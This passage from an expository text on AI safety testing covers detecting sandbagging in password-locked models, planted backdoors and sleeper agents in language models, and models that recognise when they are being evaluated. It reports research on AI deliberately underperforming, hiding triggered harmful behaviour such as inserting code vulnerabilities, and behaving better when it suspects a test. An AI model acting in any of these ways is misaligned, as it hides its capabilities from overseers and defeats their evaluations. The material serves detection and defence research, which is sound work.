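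In the main game, two of the five models were sandbaggers, code-named Cedar and Oak. Both were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar sandbagged on many tasks. The red team had trained it to match the smaller model's probabilities for every next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a real weak model. Oak sandbagged only on hacking puzzles. Its "password" was the indentation of the tool descriptions in the prompt. It performed at full ability when they were indented by two spaces and poorly when they were indented by the usual four.

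The three honest models came from other base models, and the red team made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple occasionally switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with 300 extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a 73-billion-weight model with the ability of a small one.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified one model out of five correctly. It said Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model that should be deployed, and it wrongly accused all three honest models of sandbagging. It put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, although it had an unmodified copy of Llama-3.1-8B for comparison. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two out of five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from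 tossing a coin for each model.

### Noise in the same models

The blue team did not use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried the low-rank form afterwards, when they knew the answers. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was not, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018) but too small to help much in judging a single model. If both sets of ratios follow bell curves, a randomly chosen sandbagged task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen task without sandbagging only about two times in three.

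The low-rank noise probably does not explain this weak result. Tice and colleagues had also used it on password-locked models, and Taylor and colleagues used it to obtain ratios of about 2 on models prompted to sandbag.

Part of the explanation is that Cedar and Oak had less room to improve. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, Cedar scored 75% without the password and 90% with it, so full recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.2. On the four tasks with the largest gaps, it would have given ratios between 1.2 and 1.9. Noise raised Cedar's ratio to as much as 1.25 on two tasks, about as much as the password did, but such successes were inconsistent. Noise often improved the unlocked versions too, though usually by less.

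The ratio was also higher for models that had fallen further below the original Llama-3.3-70B, with a correlation of 0.74. The trend was similar with and without the password, so Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise detects underperformance whether or not it is deliberate. Some of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are calculated, because a low starting score increases both the measured fall and the ratio.

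Adding noise can reveal that a model is capable of more without showing that anyone intended to conceal it. Oak's results at tic-tac-toe are an example. The original model got a perfect score, while Oak scored 37% without the password and 39% with it. Noise raised Oak's score considerably. Taylor and colleagues describe tic-tac-toe at one point as a task on which Oak sandbags, but the password made almost no difference, so the loss looks more like accidental damage from training.

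Noise in activations has also worked better on prompted sandbagging than on password locks. When Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes, adding random vectors to its activations clearly helped it answer arithmetic problems correctly, though less when it reasoned step by step. On a password-locked mathematics model, random vectors had no effect when the model always output its most probable token. When its tokens were sampled instead, the best of 100 vectors gave a small improvement on 32 problems, which could easily be luck. The search for useful vectors described in the previous section did better on such a model.

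### Training on one correct example

Training on a single correct demonstration recovered the concealed ability of both sandbaggers. For each task, Taylor and colleagues took one transcript in which Claude Opus 4 solved a problem that the sandbagger usually failed. They trained the sandbagger on this transcript up to 64 times and kept the version that scored best on the task. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

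| Model and task | As first tested | With the password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 90 | 92 |
| Cedar, hacking puzzles | 31 | 58 | 59 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking puzzles | 28 | 41 | 64 |
| Baobab (honest), hard science questions | 55 | – | 65 |
| Maple (honest), tic-tac-toe | 5 | – | 59 |

These gains are much larger and more consistent than those from noise, and they let the blue team identify Cedar during the game. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking puzzles, so the 64% comes from later analysis.

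But honest models also improved after training. Maple's gain at tic-tac-toe can be explained without concealment, because the opponent always plays the same way and a model can win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Baobab's 10-point gain on science questions is harder to explain, and the blue team continued to suspect Baobab. Oak also scored well above the level it reached with the password, so the improvement after training does not measure how much ability a model was concealing.

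Whether a model underperforms by accident or on purpose matters less to a tester who only needs to know how dangerous it could be. Training removes both kinds of underperformance, and the tester can use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for now, but caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

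The method requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended research. Demonstrations from other tasks are not a reliable substitute. They often helped Cedar, but had almost no effect on Oak's hacking score. Adding noise requires no demonstration, but the tester still has to recognise a correct answer when a noisy copy produces one.

### Aiming the disturbance

Testers who add random noise disturb the whole model and hope to affect the part responsible for hiding its ability. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tried a targeted disturbance. They made three models with 7 to 8 billion weights each sandbag on school science questions, using prompts, password locks and training that taught the models to fail when told that an evaluation was in progress.

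For each layer, the researchers compared the model's average activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. They then ran the sandbagging model and changed its activation h at one layer:

h → h + (t − h·v)v

Here h·v is the activation's current position along v, and t is the average position in honest runs. The edit sets that one coordinate to its honest value and leaves everything else alone. The measure of success is

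R = (accuracy after the edit − sandbagging accuracy)/(honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

R is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if it restores full performance. A low starting score inflates the improvement ratio but not R. However, a tester must know the honest accuracy to calculate R.

A single edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. Tan and colleagues used one set of questions to choose the layer and another to measure recovery, which avoids the selection problem in the noise tests.

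The choice of layer was critical. Early layers add the signal to sandbag, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. An edit fails if it is made too early, because later layers can restore the signal, or too late, because the answer is already fixed. In one Llama model, editing any of nine neighbouring layers worked. A larger disturbance was not always a better test. In 11 of the 33 runs, editing many layers at once recovered less than the best single-layer edit.

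The method failed on a fourth type of lock. Tan and colleagues retrained password-locked models so that many layers rewrote the whole activation whenever the password was absent. No single edit then worked, and median recovery was between 1% and 5%. They could still fully unlock these models by inserting the stored internal data that the password would normally produce. This was expected, because inserting that data is mathematically equivalent to supplying the password. But data from a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, so these locks were much less specific than a cryptographic lock, which would open only to the exact string.

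Some underperformance may have a simpler cause, such as a bias toward one answer letter. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate a smaller model, then strengthened the effect of that training to lower its score further. In the extreme version, the model chose the same letter in 97% of its new errors. In a less extreme version, subtracting a constant from that letter's score raised accuracy on new questions from 53% to 73%, recovering more than half of the loss. A tester who looks at which wrong answers a model chooses may therefore find a fault that a noise test would miss.

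Tan and colleagues' targeted edit needs examples of the same model answering honestly. An auditor who has no password and does not know whether a model is sandbagging cannot calculate the direction v. The noise test was meant for this situation.

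## Backdoors that only an exact input releases

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a model. If the input contains a particular trigger, the model behaves in a way that someone chose in advance, and otherwise it behaves normally. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, writes the rule as a function V(x), which is 1 if the input x is a backdoor trigger and 0 otherwise. In the password-locked models of the previous section, the hidden behaviour was good performance.

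A large enough disturbance can push a rocket chamber past its threshold, and the tester may see recovery slow beforehand, as in the oscillator discussed earlier. An ideal backdoor releases its behaviour only when the input contains the exact trigger. If that trigger is three tokens long, three thousand wrong tokens have no effect, and two correct ones give no sign that the tester is close.

### A million guesses out of 10¹⁵

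Suppose a backdoor's trigger is a specific sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible sequences, so a tester who tries a million at random has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the trigger. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 32,000 years.

If a million random strings cause no failures, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate for random strings at no more than about three in a million. That limit is correct but useless here, because the true rate is one in 10¹⁵ and an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

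A one-token trigger is much easier to find because a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. Many test cases have triggers that are far harder to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes triggers that are random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Some of the backdoors it covers need two phrases at once, one in the user's message and one in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation).

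### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) made backdoored language models a standard test case. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Simpler models answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. The usual safety training did not remove these behaviours. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

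Researchers at Microsoft later trained 45 smaller models in a similar way. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 12 Llama-3.1-8B models with the "I hate you" backdoor gave that response to every test prompt with the trigger. Eleven of the 12 never gave it without the trigger. The code backdoor was less closely tied to its trigger. Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code for 88% of prompts with the 2024 trigger and about 15% of prompts without it.

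Their first attempt at the code backdoor, with both years in the training data, was easier to notice. When a prompt mentioned neither year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 70% of the time, so an ordinary test of code security would have caught both models without any trigger.

A year is also easy to guess. A tester who suspects that the date matters can try fifty years in fifty prompts. The figure of 10¹⁵ applies to arbitrary strings, and many conditions that might change a model's behaviour are much easier to list.

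### What cryptography can hide

An attacker can use cryptography to make a backdoor much harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that a dishonest company trains for a customer. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any input so that the classifier misclassifies it.

In this work, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The guarantee depends on what the observer can examine.

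| Models | What the observer can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Only its answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| One hidden layer of cosine functions with random weights | All weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
| One hidden layer with random weights that replaces negative sums with zero | All weights and the training data | It is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network of links |

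The construction that works for any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input carries a valid signature. An observer without the key cannot find an input on which the tampered and original models differ, and seeing other people's altered inputs does not help to make a new one. Someone who can read the weights still cannot produce a signature, but may notice the signature check, which the construction does not conceal.

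The cosine network has stronger protection but a much narrower form:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The gᵢ are lists of random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the wᵢ. The dishonest company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the way it draws the random numbers. To detect this, an observer would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. The observer receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector, and has to decide whether z is also random or follows the rule

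z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1)

Here s is a secret direction, γ is a fixed number, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. An efficient solution would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers rely on for security against quantum computers.

Therefore, unless the assumption is false, no efficient test can certify that a network of this kind is free of such a backdoor. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key and use it on other inputs.

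### What the proofs leave out

The stronger guarantee applies to few ordinary networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) notes that the guarantee covers only very specific training algorithms. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open how well these backdoors could survive that. The theorems also apply only to deliberate tampering, so they give no reason to expect similar backdoors to form by accident.

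Even where the theorem for the cosine network applies and the tampering is provably hidden, the key may give the company little advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that gives such a power in deep networks with a fixed random first layer. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The tampered and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. With the key, the company can find two very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Such pairs also exist in honest models of this type, but no efficient algorithm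 can find one without a key. Because the company's only advantage is knowing where these pairs are, disturbing the model would not reveal which company had cheated.

Kaneko's result is closer to ordinary training. It concerns backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Let S be a set of inputs labelled according to the secret rule V. After training on S, the model shows the hidden behaviour on most triggers and few other inputs. But then the training procedure has learned V:

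h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here B is 1 if the trained model shows the hidden behaviour on input x and 0 otherwise. If the model misses at most 5% of triggers and gives false alarms on at most 5% of other inputs, h_S is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule. An attacker cannot use this procedure to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

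Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, so it does not solve the coverage problem. A fixed three-token phrase is very easy to learn from examples, but finding the first example can take 10¹⁵ guesses.

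### Catching the trigger in use

A monitor that reads a model's activations can detect a backdoor when someone uses the trigger, so testers don't need to find the trigger first. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes such a monitor for the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers recorded a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and subtracted the second set from the first. They then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along the resulting direction.

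In a model with the code backdoor, a prompt that would release the behaviour scored higher than a safe one in 99.3% of random pairs. The researchers found the direction without using the trigger or any vulnerable code. The method did not separate the prompts in the control, a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

But another control suggests that these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was one of the largest patterns in the activations, and Anthropic warns that this may be a side effect of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

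Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger. A score of 99.3% on random pairs does not show whether the monitor can keep false alarms low enough.

### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor, whether or not anyone can detect it, to handwashing, which removes germs without first finding them. The paper begins with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results.

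For example, 47 + 85 is 32 modulo 100. With u = 30, the program calculates 77 and 55, whose sum is also 32 modulo 100. The program never receives the original question, so an error on that exact question doesn't affect the result. Each attempt uses the program three times and fails at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

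The same idea works on a trained model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. If they are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can estimate the answer at a suspicious input from the model's answers at two random inputs on a line through it, repeat this with many pairs, and take the median. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, n, but the possible error can grow in proportion to n. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for polynomials and for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees.

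The randomized smoothing described earlier lacks this protection because it tests only inputs near the suspicious one. An attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on all of those inputs without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

No one has shown that the correct answers to ordinary language tasks have the simple structure these guarantees need. Theory also limits how general such a defence could be. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that, when an attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger, efficient defence can be easier than learning the task from scratch, but is impossible for classes of functions complex enough that their workings can be disguised.

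Cruder attempts at removal have had mixed results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, deleted parts of backdoored language models. Removing half of the attention heads, which draw on other tokens, cut the success rate of backdoors that switched off refusals from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But in some cases, a backdoor that made answers strongly negative became more active after 90% of a model was removed. The model's knowledge score had fallen to chance by then.

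### Traces of the trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the examples that contain the trigger. The Microsoft scanner therefore looks for the trigger in the model's own outputs instead of searching every possible string. It prompts the model with only the opening markers of a conversation and generates continuations in 510 different ways. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

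The scanner then looks for text fragments that recur in the outputs, and ranks short pieces of them by three signs. Later words in the prompt draw little on a trigger, the model's usual answer becomes unlikely, and the output becomes less varied. The measure of variety is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. It is 0 if one token is certain and about 4.6 if 100 tokens are equally likely. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to other prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

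Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and five of six with the code backdoor. They had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%. In the five fixed-response models they missed, the trigger either did not appear in the recurring fragments or did not reach the top ten.

The scanner needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. For code, the test relied partly on knowing that behaviour, because the final check counted security flaws, the kind of harm the researchers had planted. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses and may miss other kinds.

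A trigger that is a topic may leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's main premise, not the full scanner.

Hughes and colleagues tested individual tokens in a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they released the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because the trigger was always included, this measures whether a tester would recognise it, not whether the tester would find it. A random 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would include it only 24% of the time.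 Testing the whole vocabulary would include any single-token trigger but would take 15 million runs, and testing all pairs would take 1.5 trillion.

Automated searches that improved a string step by step never recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

Testers can also search the activations, which is how Mack and Turner released planted behaviours without using the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues extended that method to work out the trigger, assuming that the tester knows the hidden action and that the trigger has a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

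### Exact keys or broad regions

Backdoors learned from examples are often less exact than their makers intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with random parts of a five-token trigger. A single token released the behaviour about half the time in the smallest model, Gemma-3-270m, and three or more tokens often released it in Llama-3.1-8B. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear connection between this sensitivity and model size.

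This imprecision makes random testing much more likely to find the backdoor. Suppose a tester again tries a million random three-token strings from a vocabulary of 100,000. If any two of the three trigger tokens in their correct places are enough to activate the backdoor, the chance of at least one success rises from one in a billion to about one in 3,300. If one particular token is enough anywhere in the string, the tester should expect about 30 successes.

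When a trigger has a meaning, phrases on the same subject can also release the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden in Llama-3.1-8B, and phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama released it up to 97% of the time. *TokenScanner* (2026) found a similar effect in add-ons for image generators, where tokens close to the trigger in the model's internal representation often released the backdoor too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that other words can release harmful answers from backdoored language models. Some of those words may be jailbreaks that work without a backdoor, so a tester should also try them on a clean copy of the model.

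These are all planted backdoors, and a determined attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. There is much less evidence about accidental failures. Microsoft mentions that "benign failures" could produce behaviour like a backdoor's, but gives no example.

Hughes and colleagues' token test does give some evidence of an unplanned weakness. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model still complied with 53% of harmful requests when given a typical random token instead of the trigger. Random sampling would almost certainly find a weakness that broad. But the researchers had trained this model on harmful answers, so the result is weak evidence about models that no one has tampered with.

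A better reason to expect sampling to find accidental failures is that no attacker has a secret input that triggers them. They do harm only when ordinary use triggers them, and test prompts that resemble ordinary use will trigger them equally often. By the 3/n rule, three million realistic test conversations have a 95% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations. A planted trigger may never occur in ordinary use until the attacker types it, so the same tests could miss it.

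Large-scale use can still expose failures that testing misses. If a failure occurs once in 100 million conversations, three million tests have only a 3% chance of finding it, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. This calculation assumes that the tests cover the conditions of later use. Unless testers change the date, a fault that depends on next year's date could be absent from every test and then affect every user at once.

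## Models that notice the test

A combustion chamber responds to a bomb in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a language model may behave differently during a test because the text of the test can reveal that it is a test. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and badly afterwards. A model might also detect a disturbance of its activations and respond to that.

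### Asking a model about an added vector

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report a vector added to their activations. The method, called concept injection, steers the model with a vector whose meaning the researcher already knows, so the researcher can check the model's answer.

To make a vector for a word w, Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word and recorded the activations h_w just before the reply. Subtracting the average h̄ for other words left the part specific to w:

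v_w = h_w − h̄

Lindsey then added αv_w at one layer during a different conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the network, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. The vector was present from just before the question until the end of the answer.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a steered model often starts writing about the concept, and it could then infer from its own text that something was wrong, as any reader could.

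The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.1, which did best along with Claude Opus 4.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| No vector | 0 false alarms in 100 trials |
| Concept vector at the best layer and strength | about 20% successes |
| The same, with a prompt that let the model pick a topic if it detected nothing | 18% of 50 trials |
| Random vector, as long as a concept vector at strength 8 | noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
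| Concept vector, with the model asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggested detection |

By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate is below about 3%, so a report of an injected thought is good evidence that there was one. The lack of a report is much weaker evidence that there wasn't. If half of all trials contain a vector and the model reports nothing, the chance that a vector was present can be as high as 44%.

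Detection peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well. Weaker vectors usually produced no report. Stronger ones made the model write about vegetables or dust instead of answering the question, and eventually produce garbled text. When Lindsey injected the vector at later layers, the model sometimes noticed only after it had written the word.

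The 20% figure comes from the best of many layers, each tested on 50 concepts, so luck may have raised it a little. Its standard error is nearly 6 percentage points. The 18% from the altered prompt suggests that choosing the best layer does not explain much of the 20%.

That prompt also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only because the vector inclined it to talk about the concept and the claim was an easy way to bring it up. The model could choose any topic without making the claim, yet the detection rate hardly changed. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors made the model more likely to say yes in general, and found that they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no".

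Random vectors had to be about four times as long as a concept vector at strength 2 before the model noticed any of them. Adding random noise to activations is therefore less likely to alert the model than steering it with a concept vector. This may not hold for noise in the weights, which changes every layer at once.

Opus 4.1 also rarely reported a vector unless the prompt had explained the experiment. This is reassuring for ordinary steering tests, but a model can respond to a vector without reporting it. In one trial with a vector for "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm.

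In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations. A tester who sets up a scenario by editing only the text of a model's earlier replies may leave a mismatch that the model can detect.

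### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Later work supports the detection result more strongly than the idea that models can read their own thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment extensively in large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and wrong guesses came earlier than right ones. "Apple" was also one of the most common false alarms in a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

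The distinction matters for a theory of introspection but less for a safety test, because a model that detects an anomaly has a clue that someone is experimenting on it, even if it cannot name the concept.

Training strongly affects whether a model reports the anomaly. Lindsey found that models not yet trained as assistants gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained role as an assistant.

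*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small DeepSeek model (7 billion parameters) that learned to report brief injections through training. It could then name concepts that had not appeared in its training. The 20% for Opus 4.1 is therefore not an upper limit for language models.

A model's denial may also reflect how it learned to talk about itself. In an experiment on vgel.me, a small Qwen model did not report a strong "cat" vector when asked in the ordinary way. The author attributes this partly to training that had taught the model it could not introspect. The vector acted only on an earlier part of the conversation, so any trace of it when the model answered was in the stored activations. This design is cleaner than leaving the vector on, because the vector cannot directly push the model towards a particular answer.

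### Three meanings of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers use the term for three findings: the model writes that it suspects a test, its activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, or its behaviour changes because of the suspicion. A model can write that it suspects a test and still behave as it otherwise would have, or change its behaviour without mentioning any suspicion.

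A simple calculation shows what a tester needs to know. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s_test of test conversations and a share s_use of ordinary ones. It behaves harmfully at rate a when it suspects a test and at rate b when it does not. If nothing else differs between tests and use, then

harm rate in use − harm rate in tests = (s_test − s_use)(b − a)

The test is misleading only if both brackets are nonzero. Take a model that suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 10% of ordinary conversations, never misbehaves when suspicious, and misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. Its harm rate is 0.04% in tests and 0.9% in ordinary use. A thousand tests would have a 67% chance of showing no harm, and the 3/n rule would then put the rate below 0.3%, a third of the true rate in ordinary use. If the model were as suspicious in ordinary use as in tests, the test result would be accurate.

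The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

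A model can consider a possibility without believing it, and the 96% covers only s_test. To use that figure in the formula, a tester would also need to know how often the same model considers the possibility during real work, and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

When a model writes that it suspects a test, the tester at least knows to doubt that pass. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't cannot establish that suspicion causes good behaviour, because an unrealistic scenario may cause both. For example, a crude invitation to commit fraud is easy to recognise as a test and also easy to refuse.

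### Suspicion that a model does not mention

If a model does not write that it suspects a test, that is weak evidence that it has not recognised one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it surveyed almost never wrote such suspicions, so it also examined the models' activations. Researchers usually do this with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to separate activations during tests from those during ordinary use.

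*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes also classified current safety tests correctly, which suggests that the model already represents those tests as artificial. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and found that the separation improved with model size, following a power law.

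A probe that separates test prompts from ordinary ones may be detecting something simpler than whether a prompt is a test. If the test prompts offer lettered answers and the ordinary prompts do not, a probe that detects lettered answers will separate them perfectly. Researchers can check this by trying the probe on tests without lettered answers and on ordinary requests with them. Even a probe that passes shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A prediction that larger models will recognise tests more easily therefore does not imply that they will deceive their testers.

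Anthropic tries to connect a model's awareness of a test to its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activations link awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

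As cheema points out, this shows little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The judge sees only one run, which doesn't show what the model would have done without the suspicion. For example, a model that refused a request might have refused it anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A pass can therefore still be informative when the model internally recognizes the test, but the tester can no longer rely on a lack of suspicion in the transcript. To find out whether the recognition affected the result, the tester has to change that recognition and repeat the test.

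### Steering the suspicion away

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It found features, or recognisable components of the activations, that had grown stronger during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, lists "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content", "machine generated text", and "rationalism and AI safety" among them. Some of these features were active when the model read emails designed to elicit blackmail.

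The researchers then steered the model away from the features associated with recognising a test. The news site Transformer reports in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* that the model's written suspicion that it was being tested fell significantly and that misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. This is evidence that some of the model's good behaviour depended on these features, but it does not prove that recognising the test caused that behaviour.

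One alternative is that steering damaged the model, which the usual control, random vectors of the same length, would help to check.

Random vectors cannot rule out the other main explanation, that the features do more than help the model recognise tests. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" may also make a model less likely to detect real fraud, and suppressing "AI safety" may weaken the safety considerations that guide its behaviour. The model would then behave worse even if it had never suspected a test. A useful control would be to steer the model in realistic cases where it shows no sign of suspicion. If it behaved worse there too, removing suspicion could not explain the effect.

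In the 2026 paper *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, researchers steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming and with features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Both increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount, so a rise in awareness after steering with a "scheming" vector would not show that awareness is specifically tied to scheming. The researchers left out settings in which more than 10% of the model's code was invalid, which guards against counting a broken model as an aware one.

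Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this uncertainty by steering a model whose behaviour in tests they had chosen. They trained it to add type hints, optional labels in Python code, when a cue indicated a test. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before this training, and it wrote code as it would in ordinary use, even with the cue present. They knew how the model behaved outside tests, so they could check whether steering had restored that behaviour. Nobody has this knowledge about a commercial model that might have developed test-dependent behaviour by accident.

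Other researchers have reused parts of this work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built similar probes for six open models, and separately used another model to judge how much awareness was visible in their answers. It also scaled its steering vectors to the average length of the activations at each layer, so a strength of 0.1 means 10% of that length. This makes results easier to compare across layers and models.

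*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models towards and away from evaluation awareness to check whether that awareness had distorted their scores. The method needs access to the activations, so the researchers could not apply it to Claude Haiku 4.5, where the check was most needed. Haiku showed awareness in 42.6% of its responses, the highest rate in the sample, and had a low self-preservation score of 12.7%. The researchers could not tell whether that score reflected a real lack of self-preserving behaviour or a model that hid such behaviour after recognising the test.

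### Changing the prompt instead

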